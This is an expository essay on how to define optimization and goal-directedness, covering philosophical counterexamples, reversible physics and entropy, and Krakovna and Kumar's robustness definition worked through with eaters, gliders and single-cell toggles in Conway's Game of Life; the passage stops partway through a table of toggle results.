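The obvious reply, that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out, faces two counterexamples. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, though it isn't crouching there for cream. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) adds a case in which the cat really is waiting for a mouse, but if one had appeared, the cat's owner would have produced some salmon at that moment and the cat would have lost interest and let the mouse escape.

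Requiring the cat's psychological state to stay the same long enough to finish the hunt would deal with the salmon, but not with outside interference. We could also exclude obstacles, as Andrew Woodfield suggested, but then we have to say what an obstacle is, and a full list would be endless. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the result, the condition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, and the same is true of any other goal.

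Flint's definition is also a counterfactual account, because it concerns what would happen from other starting states. Under this definition, a cat at an empty mousehole is outside the basin for catching a mouse, because the complete state contains no mouse. A dead cat is also outside that basin, so the definition doesn't capture the difference between the two cats, which is what Scheffler wanted explained. The cream example is less of a problem if the target set is "the cat has eaten", but someone has to choose that description.

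Frederick Adams replies that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. A thermostat dial set to 20 degrees represents that temperature even if the heater is too weak to reach it. This would solve the problem of failure and exclude the marble, since nothing in the bowl represents the bottom. Critics object that a thermostat represents a temperature only metaphorically. The requirement may also be too strong for Flint, because it would exclude the tree unless something inside the tree represents its full height.

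Tugby concludes that goal-directedness may have to be a real property that explains what a system would do, rather than a summary of it. This avoids the counterexamples but gives up the original aim of defining goals in terms of ordinary mechanical behavior. It also doesn't offer a test for identifying which patterns on a Life board have goals.

### Direction from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock explain goal-directed behavior by something outside the system, whereas the accounts so far usually explain it by something inside. In their "field theory", a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that directs it. For example, the sound of a ship's engines surrounds a homing torpedo and guides it back from wherever it strays within range. The field accounts for plasticity because it covers many starting points, and for persistence because it still surrounds the torpedo after an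 error.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, apply this to purely physical systems as well as living ones. They disagree with the biologist Ernst Mayr, who separated processes that simply follow natural laws, such as a rock's fall, from those that a built-in program controls. They argue that being goal-directed requires some freedom from the field, and that determinism doesn't rule this out. Their example is a helium balloon drifting around a room. Physical laws fix the path of every atom, but the balloon's movement fixes only the atoms' average position, and each atom can be anywhere inside the balloon.

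The ball in the valley fits field theory well, since gravity and the slope act on it wherever it goes. Anyone who thinks the ball shouldn't count will see this as a reason to reject the theory. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama propose instead that goals are temporary attractors in the activity of an organism that maintains itself. The ball would not count under this definition, because it does nothing to maintain itself.

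Scheffler's problems also arise in a new form for field theory. A decoy that sounds like a ship surrounds the torpedo with the right kind of field even though no ship is there. We can use field theory to explain why the torpedo turns, but not to determine whether its goal was the ship or the loudest sound.

The eater fits the definition less well than the ball does. Each cell in Life responds only to its eight neighbors, so an eater has no effect on a glider several cells away. If a player moves the glider onto a path that misses the eater, no field guides it back.

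### Letting the ball in

Bedau thinks the marble's movement isn't goal-directed because it lacks value. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, but a marble can settle in a bowl without benefiting anything. If an animal kept its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl, the marble would move exactly as before, but it would now be part of a goal-directed system because its movement would be good for the animal. Philosophers who want to know what things are for have good reason to take this example seriously.

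A test of benefit suits optimization less well. The marble moves the same way in both cases, so the same account can be used to predict where it will end up. The test would also exclude the eater, unless a pattern of cells can have interests. The Dovetail group wants a definition because powerful AI systems could be dangerous through their ability to optimize their surroundings, and that danger doesn't depend on whether the result is good for anyone.

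Bedau also objects that if every equilibrium system counts, a faulty one will have the wrong goal. A thermostat with a bad sensor might hold a room at 30 degrees when the dial is set to 20. By the convergence test, its target is 30. The test correctly identifies where the temperature is going, which is what a theory of optimization needs, even though it gets the thermostat's purpose wrong.

Nagel overstates the risk that the category would cover nearly everything. Bedau makes the problem look larger than it is by counting the steady swing of a frictionless pendulum as a state that the system restores. Such a pendulum, like a satellite, doesn't return to its old motion after a push.

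The remaining objection is that the ball shouldn't rank alongside a homing missile. Tugby, in *Teleology*, suggests that we could accept the ball as goal-directed to a lower degree, because it recovers from a narrower range of disturbances. That works for a marble in a small bowl, but a smooth valley ten kilometers wide returns a ball from a huge range of positions, while a cheap thermostat may fail in very cold weather. If we rank systems only by how much disturbance they can absorb, the ball in the valley could easily rank above the thermostat.

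The thermostat differs from the valley in how it recovers, because one part detects the error and another corrects it. The version of Nagel's condition that requires the correcting part to be disconnectable captures this difference, and we can accept it while still agreeing that the ball reliably reaches the bottom. This version is better suited to sorting optimizing systems into kinds than to deciding which systems are optimizing.

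## Convergence when the underlying physics is reversible

A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley because friction turns its motion into heat. Describing the ball only by its position and velocity leaves out this heat, which is the random motion of atoms in the ball, the ground and the air. If we include those atoms, two balls released from different places never reach the same state, because the atoms' motion still depends on where each ball started.

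The basic laws of physics are reversible, at least to a very good approximation. Under a reversible rule, the complete present state determines the past as well as the future, so two different states can't have the same successor. A closed system that follows such a rule therefore can't converge as Flint's definition requires if we count every detailed state separately.

### Counting states

Suppose a system has a finite number of states and its update rule *f* is one-to-one, meaning that different states always have different successors. The *n* states in a basin then lead to *n* different states after any number of steps. If all of these are in the target set after some number of steps, the target set must be at least as large as the basin.

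Different starting states might instead lead to the target at different times, with the system leaving it afterward. If 1,000 states form a single loop, the system will reach any given state from every starting point but stay there for only one step. If we also require the system to remain in the target set once it arrives, *f* must send the states in that set to an equal number of different states in the same set, and therefore to all of them. Every state in the set then already has its predecessor there, so the system can never enter from outside.

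Counting doesn't work for positions and velocities, which can take infinitely many values. Halving every number, for example, is a one-to-one rule, but it squeezes the interval from 0 to 1 into half the space. Liouville's theorem rules out this kind of squeezing for a closed physical system. Each complete state of the system is a point in phase space, which has one dimension for each position coordinate and one for each momentum coordinate. University of Edinburgh lecture notes compare a large collection of these points to a fluid, since the points move around but never appear or disappear. Under the theorem, a region of this fluid can change shape as it flows, but its volume stays the same.

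The simplest case is a particle of mass 1 that moves freely along a line. If it starts at position *q* with momentum *p*, then after time *t* its position is *q* + *pt* and its momentum is still *p*. A square of starting states becomes a slanted parallelogram, because the rows with more momentum slide further. Each row keeps its length, so the area doesn't change.

The entropy of a description is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the volume of phase space that fits it. The blog post *Jaynes on Entropy* explains how this gives a version of the second law of thermodynamics. A process can't take every state that fits one description to a state that fits another unless the second covers at least as much volume.

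Flint's tree example has the same problem as his universe example. A commenter under *The ground of optimization* imagined a closed system of soil, air and fungal spores, and pointed out that entropy rises as a mushroom grows. The same is true of a tree in a sealed chamber. There must be at least as many states with a full-grown tree, counting all the ways the waste heat could be spread around, as there are states that lead to them. The tree therefore hardly optimizes by Flint's comparison of target set and basin.

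### Why Life hides the problem

Life's rule isn't reversible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the example, in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, of a single live cell surrounded by dead ones. It dies in the next generation, and nothing outside could ever detect that it had been there. An empty board and a board with one live cell therefore have the same successor.

Some arrangements of a finite board therefore have no predecessor. For example, a four-by-four board whose opposite edges join, so that every cell has eight neighbors, has 65,536 possible arrangements. Any arrangement with at most two live cells dies out in one step, because a cell needs at least two live neighbors to survive and three to be born. All 137 such arrangements (one empty, 16 with one live cell and 120 with two) lead to the empty board, so at least 136 arrangements must have no predecessor. Players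 call these Gardens of Eden, and they also exist on the infinite grid.

The eater depends on this loss of information, since nothing in the final board has to record where the glider came from.

### Two bits and a switch

A reversible rule can still make part of a system converge. Let the system be two bits, *x* and *y*, and let the rule swap them:

| Before (*x*, *y*) | After (*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|
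| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The four states lead to four different states, so the rule is one-to-one. But if *y* starts at 0, *x* ends at 0 whatever its value was before. To someone who sees only *x*, two starting states have become one, though the old value of *x* is now in *y*.

This works only once. If someone disturbs *x* and we swap again, *x* takes whatever value *y* was holding. To reset *x* reliably a second time, we need another bit that we know to be 0.

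Yudkowsky has a similar example in *Measuring Optimization Power*. A single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and you don't know which way it is set. You can force it to the right setting, but the second law then requires you to release one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat that escapes into space. The photon corresponds to *y*. By Landauer's principle, erasing each bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

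The supply of fresh bits can be partly random. In *generalized heat engine*, John Wentworth considers coins that each have a 20% chance of being heads. Each coin carries about 0.72 bits, so a reversible process could pack the information from 1,000 coins into roughly 720 of them and set most of the other 280 to a known value. Fair coins carry a full bit each, so none could be set to a known value this way.

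Maxwell's demon is an older version of the same problem. The demon operates a small door between the two halves of a box of gas and lets molecules through in only one direction, until they are all on the right. A molecule on the right may have started there or come through the door, so under reversible laws the demon's memory has to record which. *Beyond the Carnot limit* (2025) recounts Charles Bennett's resolution of the paradox, which is that a finite memory eventually fills up and erasing it takes at least as much energy as the demon has gained.

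Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, adds a case where an agent already has information about what it wants to change. If *y* starts as a copy of *x*, the pair is either (0, 0) or (1, 1). A rule that flips *x* whenever *y* is 1 will set *x* to 0 in both cases and leave *y* unchanged. The rule is reversible and uses up no fresh 0, but making the copy did use one, unless the two bits happened to match from the start. Copying *x* into a blank *y* and then clearing *x* has the same result as the swap.

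### Who chooses what to ignore

The two-bit system converges only if we leave *y* out of the description. Coarse-graining means describing a system by a few variables, so that many detailed states count as one. Rutgers University's *Coarse graining* illustrates it by dividing phase space into small cubes. Two trajectories never meet, but if they pass through the same cube, their coarse-grained versions merge.

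The same thing happens if we run the trajectories backward, so coarse-graining alone doesn't explain why systems converge as time goes forward. We also need the ignored part to start out orderly. If *y* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, *x* is just as unpredictable after the swap as before.

Yudkowsky argues that preferences determine what to ignore. You care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so the world can get better by your standards while its total entropy rises. He adds that if preferences didn't separate the variables we care about from the rest, the second law would make optimization impossible. This answer works well for people but is less helpful for the tree or the ball, which Flint wants to count as optimizing systems without referring to anyone's preferences.

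Physics doesn't settle the choice either. Barkan (2024), in *Convergence, and lack of convergence, of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium*, proves that the distance between two probability distributions over a system's exact states stays constant over time, for a broad class of distance measures. So if two observers start with different beliefs about the exact state of a gas, the laws of motion alone never bring their beliefs closer together. Probabilities for coarse-grained cells can converge, but Barkan notes that the division into cells is arbitrary.

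Daniel C narrows the choice to divisions in which the present cell determines the probabilities for the next one. Describing our two bits by *x* alone fails this test if the rule keeps swapping them, because the next value of *x* is then its previous value, which we can't work out from the present one. The requirement excludes many artificial descriptions, but it doesn't determine which cells to call the target.

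Daniel C also wants a measure of entropy that doesn't depend on an observer's beliefs. If a demon has a memory of 100 bits and has filled 60, it can store 40 more, whatever an observer believes about the contents. He therefore measures entropy by the length of the shortest program that prints the state. A memory full of repeated patterns has low entropy by this measure, and the demon can compress it to free up space. The demon's remaining capacity then depends only on the state of its memory and, to a degree he expects to be small, on the choice of programming language. We still have to decide whether we are interested in the gas or the memory.

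Adding variables that a program only sets to zero inflates a basin. In a reversible world, resetting 64 real bits of unknown value means moving 64 bits of entropy somewhere else. The additional convergence is physically real, but reversibility does not make it any more useful.

### Heat death and the return to the start

In a sealed chamber, the crew finishes the house, the power source runs out, the materials decay, and after a very long time only a uniform gas is left. Flint acknowledges in *The ground of optimization* that, in this sense, there are no optimizing systems. He doesn't find this very troubling, since people say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that both will eventually decay into gas. But he suggests either assuming that something outside the system supplies power or requiring the system to move toward its target only up to some time *T*.

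The time limit deals with the decay of the house but not with the counting argument, which already applies after a single step. The power supply is more promising because it opens the system to the outside, but energy alone isn't enough. If electricity kept flowing into the chamber and no heat could escape, the crew would eventually overheat and die. Thomas Kwa suggested in the comments that the system needs both a low-entropy power source and somewhere to put entropy, and that narrowing the state by some number of bits requires disposing of at least that many. This fits the two-bit example, where we need a supply of zeros and a place for the used bits. Relying on the outside in this way means giving up Flint's aim of always studying complete systems.

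A closed reversible system with a finite number of states doesn't even stay in equilibrium. Its trajectory must eventually repeat a state, and the first to repeat is the starting state, because any other would need two predecessors, so every trajectory is a loop. In the comments under *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (Altair, 2022), Altair concludes that long-term optimization is impossible in such a world, since the system visits all the states it can reach equally often. One reader objects that an optimizer could still affect the long run by choosing the starting state. That is true, but choosing a starting state isn't convergence, because trajectories on different loops never meet.

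Convergence can last a long time and still be temporary. Suppose a rule moves every bit one place around a ring of a million bits at each step, and all the bits start at 0 except possibly the one at position *x*. Whatever the bit at *x* was at the start, it is 0 from step 1 through step 999,999, and its original value returns at step 1,000,000. On an infinite row of bits, that value would never return.

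In an ergodic system, almost every trajectory spends time in each region in proportion to the region's size. Altair's *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* gives the example of a point that moves around a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step. Over time the point visits every part of the circle equally, and two such points always stay the same distance apart. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts that optimization is in some sense impossible in ergodic systems. But physical systems are often ergodic, and we still see houses being built in them, so the group suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory.

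This seems the right way to treat a house that stands for a century, but "temporary" needs some limits, because a gas that happens to gather in one corner for a moment has also entered a small set of states. Flint's perturbation clause helps distinguish the two, since a crew would repair a damaged house, but a disturbed gas has no particular tendency to return to the corner.

### Reversible automata as a test bed

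Altair proposed in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* that researchers who use Life should also try automata with reversible rules. Objects in Life often vanish when they collide, and Life has no equivalent of conservation of energy or momentum. Altair expects a reversible rule to have most of what Life lacks, and to give conclusions about optimization that apply better to our universe.

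One of the automata Altair suggests, the Single Rotation Rule, is simple enough to check by hand. It divides the grid into two-by-two blocks. A block with exactly one live cell makes a quarter turn, and all other blocks stay as they are. The boundaries between blocks then shift diagonally by one cell, so that cells can move from block to block. To undo a step, we shift the boundaries back and turn the same blocks the other way. The number of live cells never changes. Altair also suggests Critters and the billiard ball computer, which computes through collisions between moving "balls".

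Reversibility makes some general results easy to prove. Altair shows that when two moving patterns, like Life's gliders, come in from far away and collide, some live cells must eventually leave the area. If none did, the area would have only finitely many possible states, so it would eventually repeat a cycle. Because the rule is reversible, the area would also have been in that cycle at every earlier time, which contradicts the patterns having started far away. An exact copy of Life's eater is therefore impossible under such a rule. A reversible eater would have to emit something for each glider it absorbed, or keep growing.

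No one appears to have published a worked-out account of optimization in a reversible automaton since Altair's proposal. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* lists as an open question whether properties such as ergodicity and non-decreasing entropy can help build a richer theory of optimization. An earlier result by Luke Schaeffer, the subject of Aaronson's post, provides an example that such a theory could use. Schaeffer built a reversible automaton that is "physically universal", meaning that for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, some arrangement of the cells outside will carry it out. Some reversible automata have walls that nothing can penetrate, which makes this impossible. In Schaeffer's, the right surroundings could turn every possible pattern in a region into the same target pattern, as long as the information about the old pattern ended up outside.

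## Robustness defined for patterns in the Game of Life

In Schaeffer's automaton, the right surroundings can turn any pattern into the target, so the pattern contributes nothing. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar study the opposite case, where one pattern brings about the same result in many surroundings. They aim to make Flint's idea of robustness exact. Life is deterministic and has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment, so we need a rule for placing an eater in other surroundings before we can ask what it would do there.

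### Putting a pattern into a context

Krakovna and Kumar define a pattern as any assignment of live or dead to every cell of the infinite grid. The pattern under study, *p*, must be finite, meaning that it has finitely many live cells. Its surroundings, the context *c*, are also a pattern. A third pattern, the mask *m*, marks the cells where *p* will go. Putting *p* into *c*, which they call instantiation, produces the board

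*c*(*p*) = (*p* ∧ *m*) ∨ (*c* ∧ ¬*m*)

The symbols mean "and", "or" and "not", applied cell by cell. Each marked cell takes its state from *p*, and every other cell from *c*.

By default, the mask consists of *p*'s live cells and all the cells that touch them. The eater's mask has 28 cells, 7 live and 21 dead. The dead cells form a margin around the eater, so nothing in the context can touch it at the start.

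From *c*(*p*) onward, the board evolves by the ordinary rule of Life. A trajectory "achieves" a target set *P* if at least one of its boards, including the starting board, is in *P*. It "fixes" *P* if all its boards are in *P* from some generation on. For example, a glider crossing an empty board achieves the set containing only the board with the glider at one exact position on its path, but doesn't fix that set.

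The definition of robustness also needs a set of contexts, *C*:

*p* is robust for *P* within *C* if, for every context *c* in *C*, the trajectory that starts from *c*(*p*) achieves *P*.

*C* represents the disturbances. *p* does not meet the definition if it misses the target in even one context.

### An eater and two gliders

Let *p* be the eater, and let *P* contain only the board that has the eater in its place and is otherwise empty. Here are two contexts with the eater already in them. The gliders move down and to the right, and the second starts one cell further right than the first.

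```
first context       second context

. . O . . . . . .   . . . O . . . . .
O . O . . . . . .   . O . O . . . . .
. O O . . . . . .   . . O O . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .   . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . O O . .   . . . . . O O . .
. . . . . O . O .   . . . . . O . O .
. . . . . . . O .   . . . . . . . O .
. . . . . . . O O   . . . . . . . O O
```

In the first context, the glider travels undisturbed for four generations. These are the next three:

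```
fifth           sixth           seventh

O . . . . . .   . O . . . . .   . . . . . . .
. O O . . . .   . . O . . . .   . O . . . . .
O O O . . . .   O . . . . . .   . . . . . . .
. . O O O . .   . . . . O . .   . . . O O . .
. . . O . O .   . . O O . O .   . . . O . O .
. . . . . O .   . . . . . O .   . . . . . O .
. . . . . O O   . . . . . O O   . . . . . O O
```

In the fifth generation, the eater's top left cell has four live neighbors, so it dies in the sixth. It then has exactly three live neighbors and comes back in the seventh. By then only one live cell is left outside the eater, and it dies in the eighth, at which point the trajectory has achieved *P*.

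In the second context, the collision begins two generations sooner and goes differently:

```
fourth          sixth           seventh

. . O . . . .   . . . . . . .   . . . . . . .
O . . . . . .   . . . . . . .   . . . . . . .
. O . . O . .   . . . . . . .   . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .   . . . . . . .   . . . . . . .
. . . O . O .   . . . . O O .   . . . . O . O
. . . . . O .   . . . . O O O   . . . . . . .
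. . . . . O O   . . . . . O O   . . . . O . O
```

The eater loses its top row by the fourth generation. The four cells left in the seventh generation have no live neighbors, so they die and the board is empty in the eighth. The eater is therefore robust for *P* within a set that contains only the first context, but not within a set that contains both.

Players call the path a glider travels a lane (LifeWiki, *Lane*), and the two gliders here are on neighboring lanes. Since the eater doesn't change before a glider reaches it, a glider that starts further back on the same lane has the same collision later. LifeWiki's *Collisions of a glider with common objects* therefore lists outcomes by lane. When a glider hits a boat, a five-cell still life, the collision leaves a block if the glider is on one lane, and a glider, a boat and six blocks if it is on another.

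Krakovna and Kumar first wrote that the eater was robust to any number of spaceships traveling toward it, where a spaceship is any pattern that moves the way a glider does. Altair objected that this was true only of gliders on a particular diagonal, and perhaps only of those in a certain phase of their four-generation cycle. The phase does not matter for a stationary target, because every glider on a given diagonal goes through the same positions in the same order. The corrected post says "gliders" instead of "spaceships", but this is still too broad, because a glider traveling toward the eater on the wrong diagonal can destroy it.

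The eater isn't unusually fragile. According to LifeWiki's *Glider destruction*, a single glider can cleanly destroy all but four of the still lifes with up to 11 cells.

Krakovna and Kumar define the basin of attraction of *p* and *P* as the largest set of contexts within which *p* is robust for *P*. There is always exactly one such set, because each context passes or fails separately and the set contains all those that pass. They originally gave the eater's basin as the boards with spaceships heading toward it and nothing else. Altair pointed out that this couldn't be the largest set, because many other patterns die out on their own, such as a row of six live cells far from the eater. The post now says only that the basin includes the boards with gliders.

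### What the definition allows

Krakovna and Kumar match four of Flint's examples to patterns in Life:

| Pattern in Life | Physical counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A bottle cap | Not optimizing |
| Glider | An orbiting satellite | Not optimizing |
| Eater | A ball rolling into a valley | Optimizing |
| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | The same ball, helped by a robot | Optimizing |

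The block, like a bottle cap, stays in place and doesn't fall apart by itself. The definition excludes it because it brings about nothing more specific than its own existence and is easy to disrupt. The definition also excludes the glider because it doesn't return to its path after a collision.

Each of these verdicts depends on the choice of *P* and *C* as well as on the definition of robustness. If *p* is robust for *P* within *C*, it is also robust for any larger target set that includes *P*, and within any subset of *C*. We can therefore make any pattern count as robust by adding boards to *P* or removing contexts from *C*.

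The extreme case of adding boards to *P* is to include every board. A less obvious choice for *P* is {*c*(*p*) : *c* in *C*}, which contains only the starting boards. Every trajectory achieves this set at step zero, so the basin is the set of all contexts, as Krakovna and Kumar note when they give this example.

At the other extreme, suppose *C* has only one context. Every pattern is then robust for some target set with a single member, such as the board that results after ten generations. If *C* is empty, every pattern is robust for every target, since there is no context in which it could fail.

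Krakovna and Kumar say that a pattern seems more like an optimizing system as *C* gets larger and *P* gets smaller. They illustrate this with a still life placed among other still lifes that it doesn't overlap. Each of these boards stays exactly as it started, so the target set *P* has to include every starting board. For an eater facing a glider on the first lane, *P* needs only one member, whatever the glider's distance.

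The still lifes need slightly more space between them than the post requires. If two blocks are separated by one empty column and one block is a row lower than the other, they don't overlap, but two cells in the empty column come alive in the next generation.

Requiring *p* to fix the target instead of just achieving it would be stricter, because a trajectory would no longer pass simply by starting in *P*. The two requirements are equivalent when *P* is stable, meaning that the successor of every board in *P* is also in *P*. However, we can make any set stable by adding all the boards that follow from its members. If we do this to the set of starting boards, every pattern passes again.

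### The smallest target

Krakovna and Kumar define a minimal property as the smallest *P* for which a given *p* is robust within a given *C*. They relate this to a "behavioral objective", the goal a system appears to have, judging by its behavior in a range of situations. For an eater with gliders coming toward it, they give the minimal property as the board with only the eater.

A pattern can have several minimal properties, even if we measure size by counting boards. The trajectory of a blinker on an empty board achieves both the set containing only its horizontal form and the set containing only its vertical form. Each set contains one board, so neither is smaller.

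The eater has the same problem if every context in *C* has one glider on the first lane, starting where the diagram shows it or further back. All these trajectories pass through the first starting board above, so the set containing only that board is as small as the set containing only the eater. If we use minimal properties to work out the eater's goal, "have a glider nearby" fits as well as "be alone". Adding the empty context to *C* would rule out "have a glider nearby", because an eater alone on the board never produces a glider.

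The smallest set that the trajectories fix would be a better choice. For the gliders on the first lane, this set contains only the board with just the eater. For the blinker, it contains both orientations. When every trajectory ends in a still or repeating board, the smallest fixed set consists of exactly the boards that recur forever.

This doesn't work for a glider on an empty board, which never returns to an earlier state. A set that the glider fixes must include all its positions from some point on, but we can always remove the earliest one, so there is no smallest set. A target described "up to translation", which treats all the glider's positions as the same, would avoid this problem. Krakovna and Kumar use such a target for moving patterns elsewhere in the post.

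### The empty board

An earlier version of the post also listed the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few stray live cells on it die out. Harris, in *All of Edouard Harris's Comments + Replies*, asked whether "death" was a small target, given the many ways to be dead. Kumar replied that the target set contained only the empty board, and that the larger basin included every board with no groups of more than three live cells.

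That description of the basin is wrong, since three live cells in an L shape become a block. Even cells that don't touch one another can produce something lasting:

```
start       next

O . O . O   . . . . .
. . . . .   . O O O .
. O . O .   . . . . .
```

All five live cells die, but the three dead cells in the middle each have exactly three live neighbors, so they come alive and form a blinker. We can't tell whether a board will die out just from the size of its groups.

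Krakovna then noticed a more serious problem, which comes from the empty space around every finite pattern. Stray cells die there just as they do on an empty board. Suppose a context contains a single live cell, more than two cells away from any live cell of *p*. That cell dies in one generation without affecting anything else, so the board becomes the one *p* would have produced by itself. Because this happens for infinitely many positions of the stray cell, every finite pattern, including the block, is an optimizing system by this standard. Krakovna and Kumar removed the empty board from their examples because this result was "not very interesting".

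In *All of Pattern's Comments + Replies*, the user Pattern asked whether the block would qualify if it could survive live cells being added or colliding with it. Krakovna answered that it would if, like the eater, it could withstand something like a glider. A block rebuilds itself after losing one cell, but a single live cell right next to it can erase it.

Harris was happy to let every finite pattern count, provided we could separate independent systems. For example, if two planets 20 light-years from Earth are going to collide in less than 20 years, the universe will reach a state in which they have collided, whatever people on Earth do. That makes the universe an optimizing system of a kind, but the people don't contribute to the outcome. Harris suggested treating an eater and a distant stray cell in the same way, as two systems that we can study separately because neither affects the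 other before the cell dies.

In Life, an effect can spread by at most one cell per generation. If two patterns are *d* cells apart, measured by the greater of the horizontal and vertical distances, they can't jointly affect any cell before generation *d*/2. A stray cell takes one generation to die, so it must be more than two cells away to guarantee that it won't disturb a pattern. A stray cell exactly two cells away can still disturb one. If it is two columns to the right of a block and level with the block's top row, two cells come alive between them and form a six-cell rectangle with the block, which then turns into a beehive.

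Causal independence explains why the death of a distant cell isn't attributed to the block, but Harris doesn't give a general way to divide a board into systems. Running each context again without the pattern could make the idea more precise. The stray cell still dies without the block, but the glider keeps moving if the eater is removed. Harris also asked what happens to the targets of two independent systems when the systems come into contact, which remains an open question.

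### Disturbances from inside and outside

Flint imagines pausing a system and changing its state. Krakovna and Kumar instead put every disturbance on the board at the start. To disturb an eater after 100 generations, they would choose a context with a glider that reaches it then. They call this an embedded perturbation, and they like that Life's own rule brings it about. They add that a definition allowing outside changes during a run might also be illuminating.

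Harris saw no fundamental difference between external and embedded perturbations, because we can always expand the system until it includes the experimenter. Kumar thought that some external ones probably had no embedded equivalent.

Kumar was right, at least for Life. An experimenter could pause a run and draw a Garden of Eden some distance from the eater. A board containing a Garden of Eden has no predecessor, so no context could produce it after the first step. We could include the experimenter in a larger system, as Harris suggests, but that system would no longer follow Life's rule alone.

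The definition also leaves out a simpler kind of damage, in which the pattern is missing a cell from the start. Instantiation always copies *p* intact, so no context can start with a damaged eater. To find out whether an eater recovers from losing a cell, we would have to treat the damaged eater as a different pattern and test whether it reaches the same target. The contexts test how well an eater handles what comes toward it, and an embedded disturbance can damage it only after the run has begun.

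### Finding the pattern again

Harris also asked whether the mask stays in place during a run. A glider soon leaves the cells where it started, and other patterns merge with their surroundings. Kumar replied that the mask applies only at instantiation. After that the board is just an ordinary board, and finding the agent again would require some reverse operation, which he had not thought much about.

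The eater shows why such an operation would be hard to define. In the sixth generation of the first context, a live cell left by the collision touches the eater's left side. The rule treats it like any other live cell, so it's unclear whether to count it as part of the eater, the glider or neither. The definition avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the whole board is in *P*.

The definition therefore doesn't distinguish between a pattern that survives and one that is destroyed and rebuilt. LifeWiki describes two gliders that collide at right angles and leave an eater. A context with three well-timed gliders could destroy our eater and then build an identical one in the same place. The board would end in the target set, so the definition would count this as robustness, just as it does when the eater absorbs a glider and repairs itself. If the context contains only the two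 gliders that build an eater, even a pattern with no live cells is robust for the target "one eater and nothing else".

This seems to me the most serious gap in the construction, because the definition is supposed to describe what a pattern does. An operation that found the pattern again would reveal the replacement, provided it could follow a pattern through temporary damage. That operation alone wouldn't show whether the pattern or the context was responsible for the outcome.

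### Candidates for size

Krakovna and Kumar leave the measure of size open because they found no clearly correct one. The simplest candidate is the number of members in a set, but on an infinite grid this often fails to distinguish the cases that matter. For example, there are infinitely many places to put a glider on a lane that the eater can absorb, and infinitely many places to put a stray cell near a block. These infinities are the same size, so counting does not rank the eater above the block.

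Counting contexts is also misleading because contexts that differ only in the cells under the mask produce the same starting board. The eater's mask covers 28 cells, so 2²⁸ (about 268 million) different contexts produce each starting board. Counting starting boards would be better.

Averaging the sizes of the patterns in a target set would measure how big the patterns are, but we need to measure how much the set narrows down the possibilities. Whether we count live cells or the cells in the smallest enclosing rectangle, the average is larger for the set containing only the eater (7 live cells, 16 in the rectangle) than for the infinite set of all boards with one glider (5 and 9).

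Krakovna and Kumar also consider Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies something, and Levin complexity, which also takes the program's running time into account. They think such a measure may come closer to the sense they need. But applied to a whole target set, it can make a larger set count as smaller. "Every board" takes few words to specify, while a set containing one complicated board may take many. The set of all boards, a target every pattern achieves trivially, would then be among the smallest.

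A reader suggested measuring a board by the fewest cells we would have to turn on in an empty grid for it to evolve into that board, but noted that this doesn't work for infinite contexts. Harris proposed using the physics term "macrostate" for a set of states and measuring a macrostate by the logarithm of the number of states it contains. That works on a finite board if we treat every arrangement of cells as equally likely, but Krakovna and Kumar's patterns are on an infinite board.

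## How much disturbance patterns survive in practice

Krakovna and Kumar's definition leaves the set of contexts open, so how robust a Life pattern looks depends on which disturbances we choose to test. The smallest disturbance is a toggle, which switches one cell between live and dead. Most large patterns can't withstand even one toggle. As Flint notes, a computer built in Life stops working if almost any one of its live cells is switched off. A disturbed pattern typically explodes, then settles into ash while a few gliders escape.

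### Toggling one cell

For a block alone on an empty board, we can work through every possible toggle. Only the 36 cells of a six-by-six square centered on the block matter, because a live cell placed any further out dies without affecting anything. This map shows what remains once the board has settled after each toggle:

```
= x h h x =
x t x x t x
h x = = x h
h x = = x h
x t x x t x
= x h h x =

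= block   x nothing   h beehive   t boat
```

The middle four cells are the block, which rebuilds after losing any one of them. Adding a live cell does more damage. Of the 12 cells that touch the block, the four at the corners turn it into a boat, and the other eight leave an empty board four generations later. Adding some of the cells that don't touch the block is just as harmful. The block recovers from 8 of the 36 toggles.

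*Conway's game "Life" perturbed* (Vidunas and Vaicekauskas, 2025) counts the toggles that change each of many patterns. In its version of Life, random toggles keep happening, but so rarely that the board always settles before the next one. On an infinite board, 25 different toggles turn a blinker into something else. The count is 28 for a block, 38 for a beehive and 52 for a pond (a ring of eight cells), and it averages 32 for a glider.

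Those counts use a loose standard of survival for moving patterns, because Vidunas and Vaicekauskas treat shifted, rotated and mirrored copies as the same pattern. A glider that a toggle moves onto another path counts as surviving, even though it never returns to its old one. Life also has three standard spaceships larger than the glider, called lightweight, middleweight and heavyweight. One well-placed toggle turns the lightweight ship into a middleweight one, and another turns that into a heavyweight.

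They also ran the process on small square boards whose opposite edges join, starting each time from a block and following every toggle, then every toggle of each result, and so on. The last column below gives the long-run chance that the next toggle empties a board that isn't already empty, calculated from their figures:

| Board | Patterns reached from a block | Toggles that empty the board |
|---|---|---|
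| 5 × 5 | 9 | 57% |
| 6 × 6 | 30 | 43% |
| 7 × 7 | 42 | 46% |
| 8 × 8 | 305 | 15% |
| 9 × 9 | 7,362 | 9% |
| 10 × 10 | 513,875 | 9% |

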